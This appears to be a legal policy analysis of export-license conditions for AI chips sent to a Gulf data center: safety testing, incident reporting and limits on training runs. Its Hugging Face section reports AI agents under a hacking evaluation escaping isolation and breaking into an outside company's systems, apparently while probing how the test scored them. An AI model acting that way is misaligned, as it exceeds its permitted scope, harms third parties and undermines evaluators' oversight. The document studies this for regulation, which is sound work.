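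Clause A avoids most of these problems. Shipping a chip to the Gulf is plainly the export of an item, so BIS would not have to prove that answering a question is an export. BIS could therefore defend clause A even if a court rejected the Anthropic letter. A ruling upholding the letter would help BIS defend clause A only a little, because the letter concerned an American company's models and the Gulf company trains its own models abroad.

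The end of the episode is more useful to BIS. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Gold quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the closest known case of the government evaluating a model before releasing it from an export license requirement. The precedent is legally weak because Commerce published no test and Anthropic cooperated. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had urged Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was and what steps would remove it.

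BIS can probably use a chip license to require safety evaluations of a model if the licensed chips supplied much of the computing used to make it and the evaluations test for a threat identified in the Act. A court could still accept the car comparison, because no judge has decided how far a license condition on an item can extend to what people make with it.

### Narrow and broad tests

A narrow version of clause A would require testing only whether an AI model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A broad version would also require tests for bias, reliability and general trustworthiness. The narrow version is much safer legally because each test corresponds to a listed threat.

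| What the test looks for | Link to ECRA's purposes | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Listed threat | Probably lawful |
| Ability to attack critical infrastructure | Listed threat, if the attack is deliberate | Probably lawful |
| An agent exceeding its instructions | Needs a declared foreign policy aim or an international commitment | Uncertain |
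| Bias against particular groups | Human rights, where the model could assist abuse | Weak for most models |
| Wrong or unreliable answers | Usually none | Probably unlawful |
| General trustworthiness | Too vague to link to any purpose | Probably unlawful |

BIS would struggle to explain how some tests in the broad version further American foreign policy, even when the danger is serious. Patients could die if the data center's medical chatbot gets drug doses wrong, for example, but their own government's health regulator is the natural body to prevent that. BIS would have a stronger case for testing a few models for bias. It already considers human rights when it reviews licenses, so it could reasonably ask about a system that picks faces out of a crowd for the police, though it would have no similar reason to ask about one that recommends films.

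BIS may be able to learn about disobedient agents from a narrow test of hacking ability. Testers could put an agent on a practice network of ten servers, with permission to attack only three, and record whether it can break in and whether it leaves the other seven alone. Recording whether it stays within its permission would take almost no extra work, so BIS could defend doing so as part of a lawful cyber test even if it couldn't require a separate test of obedience.

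The government's own program for testing models also has a narrow focus. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security created a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). BIS would find it easier to justify asking a foreign company about cyber risks, which the government examines at home, than about a much longer list of risks.

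If BIS still wants some of the broad tests, it should put them in a separate condition, so that a court could strike down the bias test and leave the weapons test in place.

### Who would set the test

The obvious choice to run the evaluations is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Center cannot itself require a Gulf data center to undergo testing, but the Secretary of Commerce holds the licensing powers under the Export Control Reform Act and oversees both the Center and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS could therefore make the Center's test a license condition with little legal difficulty.

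The National Security Agency would be a less practical choice. It runs classified benchmarks under the June order, which also lets the government examine new models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A private company in the Gulf could not ordinarily see a classified test. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also lists as unclear who may see the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

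BIS could not use the order as its authority for clause A either. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for developing or distributing AI models. The disclaimer doesn't take away powers that Congress gave BIS in ECRA, and Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic only ten days later. But a version of clause A that forbade release without approval would closely resemble preclearance, and a challenger would cite the order against it.

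A foreign institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could do the testing if BIS kept control of the licensing decision. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not hand state regulators a decision that Congress had given to the Commission. The court accepted that agencies may get facts and advice from outsiders, and may sometimes make an outsider's approval a reasonable condition of their own approval. BIS could therefore accept a British test report if it had chosen the standard and could reject the report. Requiring the data center to pass whatever tests the institute might adopt in future would be legally riskier.

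BIS could also use private laboratories, as it does for chips, but it would have to change the January rule's requirement to test in the United States. Shipping chips to a US laboratory carries little risk, but a model's weights may be the Gulf company's most valuable asset, and sending them abroad would give thieves another chance to copy them. The laboratory could test the model at the data center instead. Its staff might then need their own export license, because detailed test material on pathogens or hacking tools can itself be controlled technology.

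### Whether a vague test gives fair notice

The government generally may not punish a company for breaking a rule that the company could not have understood. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own regulation on toxic waste but canceled General Electric's fine, because the regulation had not made that reading clear enough in advance.

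Clause A has the same problem. Suppose the company running the data center gives its model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology, records the score and releases the model. BIS then announces that it expected specialists to question the model for two weeks. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but a fine would be easy to challenge because the clause didn't mention this requirement.

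BIS would have some answers to a fair notice objection. The company could have asked what the clause meant, and in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court counted the chance to seek clarification in favor of a business regulation. The Gulf company might have no constitutional right to fair notice, because it is foreign and operates abroad, though the American exporter would have one. BIS could also respond to poor testing by refusing future licenses, which raises less of a fair notice problem than a fine.

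Secret standards would make the problem worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized its testing framework by the beginning of August but has not released it, so outsiders cannot tell what standards companies are supposed to meet. If clause A required the data center to satisfy that framework, the company could be legally bound by standards it was not allowed to read.

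*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that in export controls the government has long published thresholds, such as the key lengths of encryption products, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. BIS could likewise put the threshold in the license and keep the test questions secret, which would also stop the company from training its model on the answers. For example, the license could require an approved laboratory to give a harmless lab exercise to two groups of people without biology training, one using the model and the other using only the internet. The model would fail if its users completed twice as many steps as the other group. BIS would have to justify that figure, but the data center would know what it had to do.

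## Requiring incident reports

Clause B of the invented license requires the data center to report any serious incident involving its models within 72 hours. BIS could defend it more easily than clause A or clause C, because Congress expressly authorized the Commerce Department to demand information and BIS already collects many kinds of reports. Clause B also leaves the company free to keep training, selling and running its models. Its weakness is the phrase "any serious incident", which covers events unrelated to export controls.

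### The power to demand information

Section 4813(a)(8) of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Commerce to "require and obtain" from American and foreign persons the information "necessary to carry out" ECRA. Because this paragraph is about demanding information, BIS can cite it directly for the incident reports in clause B. For clause A, BIS has to argue that a general power to impose conditions includes the power to order a test.

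Paragraph (8) also doesn't mention licenses. If a court read the power to impose conditions narrowly, it might limit clause B to theft and diversion. BIS could then use paragraph (8) alone to ask the data center the same questions outside the license.

Section 4815(d)(2) requires BIS to ask every license applicant for information about the export's effect on the American defense industry. A challenger could argue that Congress wouldn't have needed this requirement if paragraph (8) already let BIS ask for anything. But requiring BIS to ask for this information doesn't limit what else it may ask for.

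The word "necessary" is a more serious limit. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected a telecommunications rule because the agency had treated access to a rival's network as "necessary" if a competitor would face almost any added cost without it. BIS therefore can't demand information just because it would be interesting. But courts give agencies broad discretion when the agencies are only seeking information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier ruling, reasoning that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

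A sensible test for requiring a report is whether BIS can name a decision under ECRA that the report would inform. Suppose the 50,000 chips arrive in five shipments. If one of the data center's models hacks into a bank after the second shipment, a report of the incident helps BIS decide whether to allow the third. A report that the model gave a customer a bad recipe would not inform any export decision.

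This test lets BIS ask about more than it can forbid. ECRA's infrastructure clause applies poorly to accidents, but BIS often needs the facts before it can tell whether a break-in was an accident. Officials also need information about events that may turn out to be harmless in order to identify "specific threats" for the President, as they are expected to do under § 4814.

The information must still help BIS carry out a valid control. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA supports every part of the November 2026 rule. If a court struck down part of that rule, reports that served only that part would lose their basis too. Clause B avoids this problem because the Gulf shipment needs a license under the older destination rules. BIS also has little experience using ECRA to ask how models behave, since its 2024 proposal for reports from American developers relied on the Defense Production Act.

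### Reports that BIS already collects

Most existing reports concern the item or the customer, but a few reach what happens after export.

| Report | Who files it, and when | Contents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain encryption products exported under a license exception | Exporter, twice a year | Product, quantity and buyer; for some components, the foreign product that contains them | Item and customer, sometimes conduct after export |
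| High-performance computers sent to certain countries | Exporter, by the end of the following month | Model, serial numbers, performance, end user and shipping details | Item and customer |
| AI chips for American-owned recipients in the five countries added in November 2026 | Exporter, by the first business day of the following month | Product, computing power, quantity, parties and their parents | Item and customer |
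| Computing power for recommendation systems that serve Chinese and other restricted companies | Exporter, in order to use the exception | Customer, aggregate TPP and the checks the exporter made | Customer and conduct after export |
| Clause B | Data center, within 72 hours | Incidents involving its models | Conduct after export |

The encryption reports are a better precedent for clause B than they first appear. When an American company sells encryption components or source code to certain foreign manufacturers, it must give BIS a technical description of the products made with them, if it knows. BIS therefore already collects information about foreign products that American items helped create, much as it would about foreign models under clause B. However, the exporter only has to describe the product, and doesn't have to report when it causes trouble.

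The reports on high-performance computers follow a 1997 law in which Congress ordered Commerce to check on these machines after they are shipped. The reports help BIS find a particular computer later, but contain nothing about the programs it has run.

Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the monthly chip reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review gives the deadline as the first business day of the next month, so an exporter that ships chips on Friday, January 29, 2027 must report them by Monday, February 1. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports would therefore not be unusually short for BIS, although working out what an AI agent did on someone else's network is much harder than copying a product number from an invoice.

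The recommendation-system report, whose contents Katten lists, depends most on conduct after export, because the exception applies only if the customer uses the computing power exclusively for recommendations. However, BIS collects the information to enforce a restriction on Chinese companies, not to make the software safer.

BIS also has a way to get information from foreign data centers that it would struggle to fine. Under the November rule, an exporter must obtain information about how a data center checks its customers. Holland & Knight explains that if the data center can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter then has a strong reason to stop the sale. BIS could enforce clause B similarly, by making the exporter hold back further chips while a report is overdue.

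None of these reports is triggered by something going wrong. The closest BIS requirement is in its rules on foreign boycotts, which make American companies report requests to join an unsanctioned boycott of a friendly country. But Congress specifically ordered those reports in the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018, whereas BIS would have to base clause B on the general wording of paragraph (8). The boycott reports are therefore stronger evidence that event-based reporting is workable than that BIS has the power to create it.

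### Which incidents are close enough to the Act

**Stolen chips or model weights.** BIS could probably require reports of both kinds of theft. If 400 chips disappear from the data center, the incident clearly falls under ECRA, because BIS licensed those chips for one user at one place and now doesn't know who has them. Stolen model weights are less directly connected to ECRA, because BIS no longer controls weights as an item. But a thief who copies the weights gets much of what the chips produced without needing any chips. If a hostile military could be behind the theft, BIS needs the report to protect against one of the threats listed in the Act.

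A requirement to report use by a barred party is tied just as closely to the Act, because the change of use that the data center reports may itself be an unlicensed transfer.

BIS should ask the Gulf data center to report only what it knows or could find out by reasonable checks. Otherwise the company could break the condition because an indirect customer lied. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need information about their customers' own customers, which existing contracts may not provide. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes the same problem for buyers in Singapore, who must disclose who will ultimately use the chips' capabilities.

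**An agent that attacks outside networks.** The connection to ECRA is looser here. When BIS explained the November rule, it mentioned "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the dangers of advanced AI. Both phrases suggest that somebody planned the attack, so, like the infrastructure clause, they fit an accidental break-in poorly. BIS can still argue that it needs a report because the break-in may be the first sign of a deliberate attack.

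**A harmful but lawful output.** Suppose the data center's chatbot persuades a lonely customer to spend his savings on a boat. This may be a serious incident in the ordinary sense, but BIS could hardly call a report of it necessary to carry out export controls. BIS could make a better case for requiring reports of "weaponized disinformation", which is also on its list of dangers, if a hostile government were using the model to run a campaign. But a broad duty to report harmful speech would be a mistake. The data center might start reading private conversations and passing them to officials, which would undercut the Act's aim of protecting human rights.

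Clause B should name the incidents it covers. Besides requiring reports of theft, access by barred users and break-ins, BIS could defend requiring them when a model has given someone substantial help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, because the Act lists weapons proliferation as a threat.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a worked case

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from outside systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on July 16.

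Suppose the Gulf company had been running those agents on its licensed chips, and everything else had happened on the same dates. Clause B would have required the company to report, because the agents ran on its own models. The clause would not have required a report from the American exporter or from Hugging Face, which is not a party to the license.

The deadline is less clear, because clause B doesn't specify when the 72 hours begin. If they began with the attack, the report was due on July 14, six days before the company knew that its agents were responsible. If they began when the company identified its agents, the report was due on July 23. A company could abuse the second rule by investigating slowly. BIS could instead start the 72 hours when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect its own model. In this case, that might have been soon after Hugging Face's disclosure, if the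 company's logs showed unusual traffic to Hugging Face.

Clause B also doesn't specify what the report must contain. Read literally, it would let the company send BIS one sentence saying that an incident had occurred. BIS would need to know which model was involved, which outside systems it entered, whether it took anything, and whether the attack was still going on. The company could send these basic facts within 72 hours and a fuller account a month later. The company should leave out working attack code, since sending it to BIS would give thieves another place to steal it from.

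The case is also a fair test of whether the report is "necessary". Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and no person seems to have set out to disrupt it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported on August 26 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. If so, the intrusion doesn't directly fit any of the listed threats. But METR published this more than five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. In July, an official who learned of the attack could not have ruled out a human attacker, and would have had good reason to worry about what else the agents could break into. BIS could probably require a report on that basis, though it would have more trouble punishing the intrusion itself.

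Clause B covers only the data center's own models, so it would not have required a report if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a customer renting the chips. BIS could require the data center to include a matching reporting duty in its rental contracts. This would be a small addition, since Katten already advises operators to write audit and suspension rights into contracts to guard against restricted customers.

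An improved clause B might read: "Within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that a model trained or run on the licensed chips has entered an outside computer system without permission, the recipient must tell BIS which model and systems were involved and whether the access continues." This wording is an invented example. BIS would need similar sentences for theft, barred users and help with weapons.

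### Who may see the reports

A company is more likely to report an incident promptly if its competitors won't see the report. Section 4820(h) requires Commerce to withhold from the public most information it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements and enforcement. This information is exempt from freedom of information requests unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

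The confidentiality protection has gaps that matter to a foreign company. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for export controls can ask to see the reports. The committee may publish information that a company gave in confidence only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. Confidentiality also doesn't stop BIS from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. BIS normally reduces penalties for companies that come forward voluntarily, but a report that a license requires may not count as voluntary. To encourage candid reports, BIS should promise in the license to treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency.

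The same secrecy makes clause B less useful for safety. Other companies could learn from a break-in and fix the same flaw, but BIS can't freely publish a database of incidents. It can still publish totals that identify nobody, and the Secretary can approve a wider release after a grave incident. BIS could also require the data center to warn the victim, who most needs to know, without going through the agency.

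### Paperwork approval

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions within a year. The agency normally has to invite public comment twice before it gets that approval. ECRA's exemption from the usual comment rules doesn't free BIS from these requirements, because they come from a separate statute.

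One license with a specially written clause B probably falls outside the Paperwork Reduction Act, since BIS is asking only one company for information. If BIS put the same clause in ten licenses, it would need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and if it put the duty in a regulation, OMB would presume that at least ten companies were affected. BIS could not treat approval as a formality, because a company penalized for ignoring an unapproved form can use the lack of approval as a defense. But the requirement would only delay a reporting program, not prevent it, since approval takes months at most and OMB can speed it up in an emergency.

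### When local law forbids the report

The Gulf data center might have to break local law to obey clause B. Its government could treat a cyberattack on a ministry as a state secret, or forbid companies from sending customer records abroad.

American courts don't let a foreign secrecy law cancel an American duty, but they may consider it when choosing a punishment. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company failed to produce bank records because Swiss law prohibited it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have thrown out the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. The decision concerned a lawsuit, not an export license, but BIS would have a hard time justifying a large fine for a report that a company could have filed only by committing a crime.

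BIS can avoid most of this with careful drafting. When it created the Data Center VEU, it excused applicants from naming customers if a law prevented them. Clause B could likewise allow the data center to leave out protected details, as long as it reported that an incident had happened and explained what it was withholding.

Drafting matters less if the host government has agreed to the reports in advance. Some governments are at least willing to help with inspections. Singapore's prime minister said in November that his government could help the US check companies there, although it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. BIS would need a similar promise from the Gulf state about reports. It would also be wise to send that government a copy of each report at the same time, because officials who hear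 about an attack on their own network from Washington may be less cooperative next time.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, which can include making them file reports. Whether it limits clause B depends first on who has to file.

The Gulf company almost certainly has no First Amendment claim. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The organizations in that case were close partners of American groups and shared their name, but the Court treated their legal separateness as decisive. Likewise, if an American cloud company ran a Saudi data center through a Saudi subsidiary, the parent could object to a duty placed on itself, but the subsidiary could not invoke the parent's rights.

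An American operator does have rights, even when it has accepted a government benefit. In the first round of the same dispute, in 2013, the Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV and AIDS. The government could decide how the groups spent its money, but could not use the money to control what they said outside the program. A court could apply similar reasoning to a license, although a license is not a grant. BIS could safely ask an American operator for facts about an incident on licensed chips, but it would be legally vulnerable if it made the operator declare that openly publishing model weights is irresponsible.

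Reports about harmful speech fall between those examples. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment when it required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The reports forced companies to take positions on controversial questions. A duty to report "harmful outputs" would have the same problem, since an American operator would have to decide which of its model's lawful statements were harmful and tell the government.

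Confidentiality again helps BIS. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to giving information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the Commission would see it. An American operator that had to tell BIS in confidence that its AI agent broke into a server would have a weak claim. The claim would be stronger if BIS planned to publish the report under the operator's name, though courts would probably still uphold a requirement to provide a short statement of undisputed facts.

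## Limiting training runs

Clause C of the invented license bars the Gulf company from starting a training run of more than 10^26 operations without consent, presumably from BIS. Requirements to test models and report accidents leave the company free to build what it likes, but clause C means BIS could block a model before it is built.

The US government has long controlled what people do with exported computers, but nearly always based on who will benefit from a computation and what it is for. A limit based only on the size of a training run would be new. BIS could probably defend such a limit if it triggered a review for weapons and cyberattack risks, but BIS could get much the same result with less legal risk by licensing fewer chips.

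### Supercomputer safeguard plans

In the 1980s, governments worried about supercomputers for some of the reasons they now worry about AI chips. The machines could simulate nuclear explosions, help design missiles and break codes. The US government often required a safeguard plan for sales to countries it did not fully trust. The plan set out what the machine could compute and who could use it.

A well-known case is the Cray X-MP that India bought for weather forecasting in the late 1980s. India had asked for the X-MP/24, which had two processors. American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons research, and after long negotiations they approved the X-MP/14, which had one. India agreed to use it for monsoon forecasting and related research, and not for nuclear or missile work.

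By the late 1990s, the EAR listed safeguards the government could choose to require. It could require the buyer's security staff, guided by the exporter's representatives, to guard the computer around the clock, approve each user and read the usage logs every day. It could also require them to inspect a program before it ran, or suspend a run in progress to check whether it fit the license. The importing country's government had to certify the safeguard plan.

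Suspending a run is very close to what BIS could do under clause C. The government treated individual computations on a machine in another country as something an export license could control. These safeguards began under the 1979 Act, and no court appears to have reviewed them. But Congress did not rule out such terms when it wrote ECRA in 2018.

The safeguards, however, restricted what the computer was used for, not how much it was used. Indian meteorologists could run weather simulations of any length the machine could handle, but even a ten-minute calculation for a bomb would have broken the agreement. The US government limited how much India could compute by selling it a less powerful computer.

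### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS took a similar approach to AI in a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement covered training models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS warned that a seller might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud provider that would train such a model. A provider that already had the chips might need a license before using them this way, and so might an American who helped with the training. In each case, the requirement depended on whether the party knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

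In this statement, BIS explained how its existing rules on weapons and military intelligence applied to AI training, and created no new control. Under those rules, a cloud provider could train a very large shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, as long as it had no reason to expect a military use. The Gulf company has no customers from D:5 countries, so the statement would not affect it however large its models grew.

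According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS guidance that month advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A large data center was a reason to ask more questions about the customer, but BIS did not limit what the customer could train there.

### The remote access rule

The remote access rule of November 2026 is much broader. Under its central section, 15 CFR § 744.24, a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips are going to a data center that serves "restricted companies" on a scale of more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies even if the models have no military use. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, and WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception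 for those that American companies run. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

The threshold is low. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips exceed it, as do five racks of the newer GB200. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive in a year without a license.

BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share resources and workloads over a network. If a provider rents Chinese companies 400 H200s in Jakarta and 400 in Kuala Lumpur, each site is well below the threshold. But if the two sites work as a single pool, their total is about 12.7 million TPP, and new chips for either site need a license.

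**Indirect access.** Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that computing power rented by a customer from an unrestricted country also counts if the customer uses it to train models for a restricted company, to help train them, or to supply that company with models. Read literally, the last of these uses could cover a French developer that sells a Chinese bank access to its chatbot.

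**Knowledge.** A seller "knows" about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS also presumes knowledge when a data center cannot or will not show how it screens its customers. The screening must cover who owns and controls each customer, because BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that restructure to hide their origin. A seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before shipping.

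**Changed use.** Chips can come under the control years after they arrive. If a data center begins serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips don't move. The chips' owner or operator must then get a license, even if it had no part in the original shipment. Jones Day says a seller who ships without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement.

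A data center that was already serving restricted companies on this scale has until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that BIS left it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

BIS justified all this by saying that restricted companies could use models trained on so much computing power to develop better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, spy on or disrupt computer systems, steal algorithms, and spread disinformation. Most of these dangers correspond to threats that Congress listed in ECRA, though algorithm theft does so only loosely. They all involve people BIS distrusts. BIS made no finding that a large training run is dangerous when an ordinary company carries it out, and it would need such a finding for clause C.

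### Regulating the chip and regulating the service

BIS advised cloud companies in January 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them, and data centers grew up in nearby countries to meet the demand, according to National Law Review.

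WilmerHale writes that in the remote access rule, BIS appears to claim authority over renting out computing power as well as over the chips. The firm thinks it is unclear whether ECRA supports all of that claim, and notes that BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have settled the question. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because restricted companies already needed a license to receive the chips themselves.

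BIS is right that extending the controls to rented chips serves their purpose, since a Shanghai laboratory can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. But a good reason to close this gap doesn't show that Congress gave BIS the power to close it.

The answer depends on whether BIS is regulating the chip or the service. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H200s to the Shanghai laboratory. BIS can refuse further chip exports to that data center because of the rental, since ECRA plainly allows it to regulate exports according to their use. But it cannot forbid the rental contract itself, because ECRA does not let it directly regulate a foreign company's business activity.

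BIS wrote § 744.24 as a control on chips, and it requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an item. National Law Review notes that the section doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. The Shanghai laboratory could still rent 1,000 chips in Texas, because nobody has exported them. If BIS were regulating the computing service itself, it would have little reason to leave out the American data centers it can most easily reach. The gap helps BIS show that it stayed within its authority, but a challenger could use it to argue that the control isn't necessary, since restricted companies can get the same computing power in the United States.

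| Situation | What BIS relies on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A seller ships new chips to a data center that serves restricted companies above the threshold | The export of an item for a known use | Firm |
| A data center takes on such customers after November 19, 2026, using chips it already has | A change of end use, which counts as a transfer | Probably sound, but open to challenge |
| A data center had such customers before that date and changes nothing | The 90-day deadline, and a new reading of a 2023 rule | Weak |

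For chips already in place, BIS relies on ECRA's definition of a transfer, so it must show that the end use has changed. A challenger could argue that nothing has changed when a data center replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, because the chips are still training models and the same company still runs them. BIS could answer that, for export control purposes, training a model for a Japanese carmaker is a different use from training one for a Chinese military supplier. BIS's reading is the more natural one for a national security statute, though the agency's advice since 2009 would count against it.

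The license requirement is harder for BIS to justify for customers who predate the rule. No chips have moved and no use has changed, and WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the required licenses would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", so BIS may be relying on its power over the next chips the data center orders rather than any power over those the data center already has.

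BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were unlawful all along. Since 2023, its rules have required a license for chips that are "for an entity" with a headquarters or parent in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says those words have always covered data centers where such a company was the buyer or remotely used more than 50 percent of the computing power. It has told companies that took a narrower view to report themselves.

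Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and even supporters of the rule have described it in ways that are hard to reconcile with those assertions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praises the rule as a step toward closing loopholes that China had used for years, and a loophole is normally something the old rules allowed.

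Clause C avoids most of this dispute. When the Gulf company trains its own model, it isn't providing a service to anyone, so the 2009 advice does not apply. The shipment needs a license because of its destination, and the company would know about the limit before it accepted the chips. A court could therefore reject BIS's treatment of existing customers and still uphold clause C. A ruling that accepted BIS's treatment of changed uses would help clause C a little, because it would confirm that BIS can control what people do with chips after delivery.

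Clause C restricts only runs that the recipient carries out, so the recipient could rent 40,000 chips to a French developer, which could then train a model of any size. BIS could close this gap by extending the clause to every run on the licensed chips, but that would restrict the rental business and revive the dispute. BIS could still defend the extension as a condition on the chips, much as it once proposed to cap the computing power that a validated data center provided to parties of concern.

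### How capacity relates to the size of a run

The 12 million TPP threshold does not limit training runs. TPP measures how fast chips can work, while clause C counts how many operations a company performs in total. The two are related by time:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Twelve million TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, it runs at 3 × 10^17 operations a second and takes about 330 million seconds, or about 10.5 years, to reach 10^26 operations.

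| H200s used for one run | Aggregate TPP | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| 5,000 | 79 million | 1.6 years |
| 8,000 | 127 million | 1 year |
| 50,000 | 792 million | 58 days |

A Chinese company that rented just under the threshold could in theory finish a run of 10^26 operations in 2037. In three months it could perform only about 2 percent of those operations. The Gulf company could finish the same run in 58 days, and § 744.24 would not apply, because no restricted company is involved. The threshold limits how much computing power restricted companies may have before someone must apply for a license, and BIS evidently did not design it to separate safe training runs from dangerous ones.

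Clause C is also flawed because it counts every operation equally, regardless of the length of the numbers. Companies increasingly train models partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H200 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At the same share of peak speed, the 50,000 chips would then reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company could therefore cross the limit sooner by using a coarser number format, without building a more capable model. The chips' TPP would be the same in either format, because BIS adjusts TPP for the length of the numbers. BIS could fix clause C similarly by defining the limit in 16-bit operations and counting each 8-bit operation as half.

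### A limit on how large a model may be

An end-use control normally depends on what someone will do with an item, and often on who they are. Under clause C, a trustworthy company may train models for any lawful purpose, but only up to a certain size. It isn't obvious that "training a large model" is a different end use from "training a model".

For the Gulf license, BIS may not need to settle this. The shipment already requires a license, so clause C only has to be a valid condition on how the recipient uses the chips. The length of a computation is part of how someone uses a computer. The question would matter much more if BIS wanted the same limit in Frankfurt, where an ordinary data center needs no license. BIS would then have to write a new end-use control requiring a license based solely on the size of the run.

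BIS has used size thresholds in end-use controls before. Since October 2022, it has required licenses for many items that will go into a supercomputer in China, and it defines a supercomputer partly by a speed of at least 100 petaflops for 64-bit calculations. It also requires licenses for items that will go into rockets with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries. Both thresholds apply only in countries that BIS distrusts. BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations to control the weights of unpublished models, and that control restricted only who could receive a finished model.

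The size of a training run is also a worse guide to danger than the range of a rocket. A rocket that flies 300 kilometers can carry a warhead that far, whatever its builders intended, but a very large model may only forecast the weather. A company could train a much smaller model on virology data alone and stay far below the limit. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold that covers the most capable models this year may miss equally capable ones in 2029.

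A challenger would rely on these mismatches to argue that clause C goes further than necessary. BIS would have two good replies. First, larger runs do tend to produce more capable models, and BIS can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. If it waits for the tests in clause A, the weights may already be on a server where someone can steal them. Second, clause C doesn't ban large runs. BIS would use size only to decide which runs to review more closely, as it did when it suggested closer review of data centers above 10 megawatts.

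This second reply works only if BIS reviews each run and has to give a reason for refusing. Clause C lists no reasons, so BIS could refuse consent because it fears a biological weapon, is short of staff, or wants American companies to stay ahead. ECRA lets BIS protect American military superiority, and BIS might find clause C easier to defend on that ground than as a safety measure. But BIS would then have to explain why it had approved 50,000 chips for the same company.

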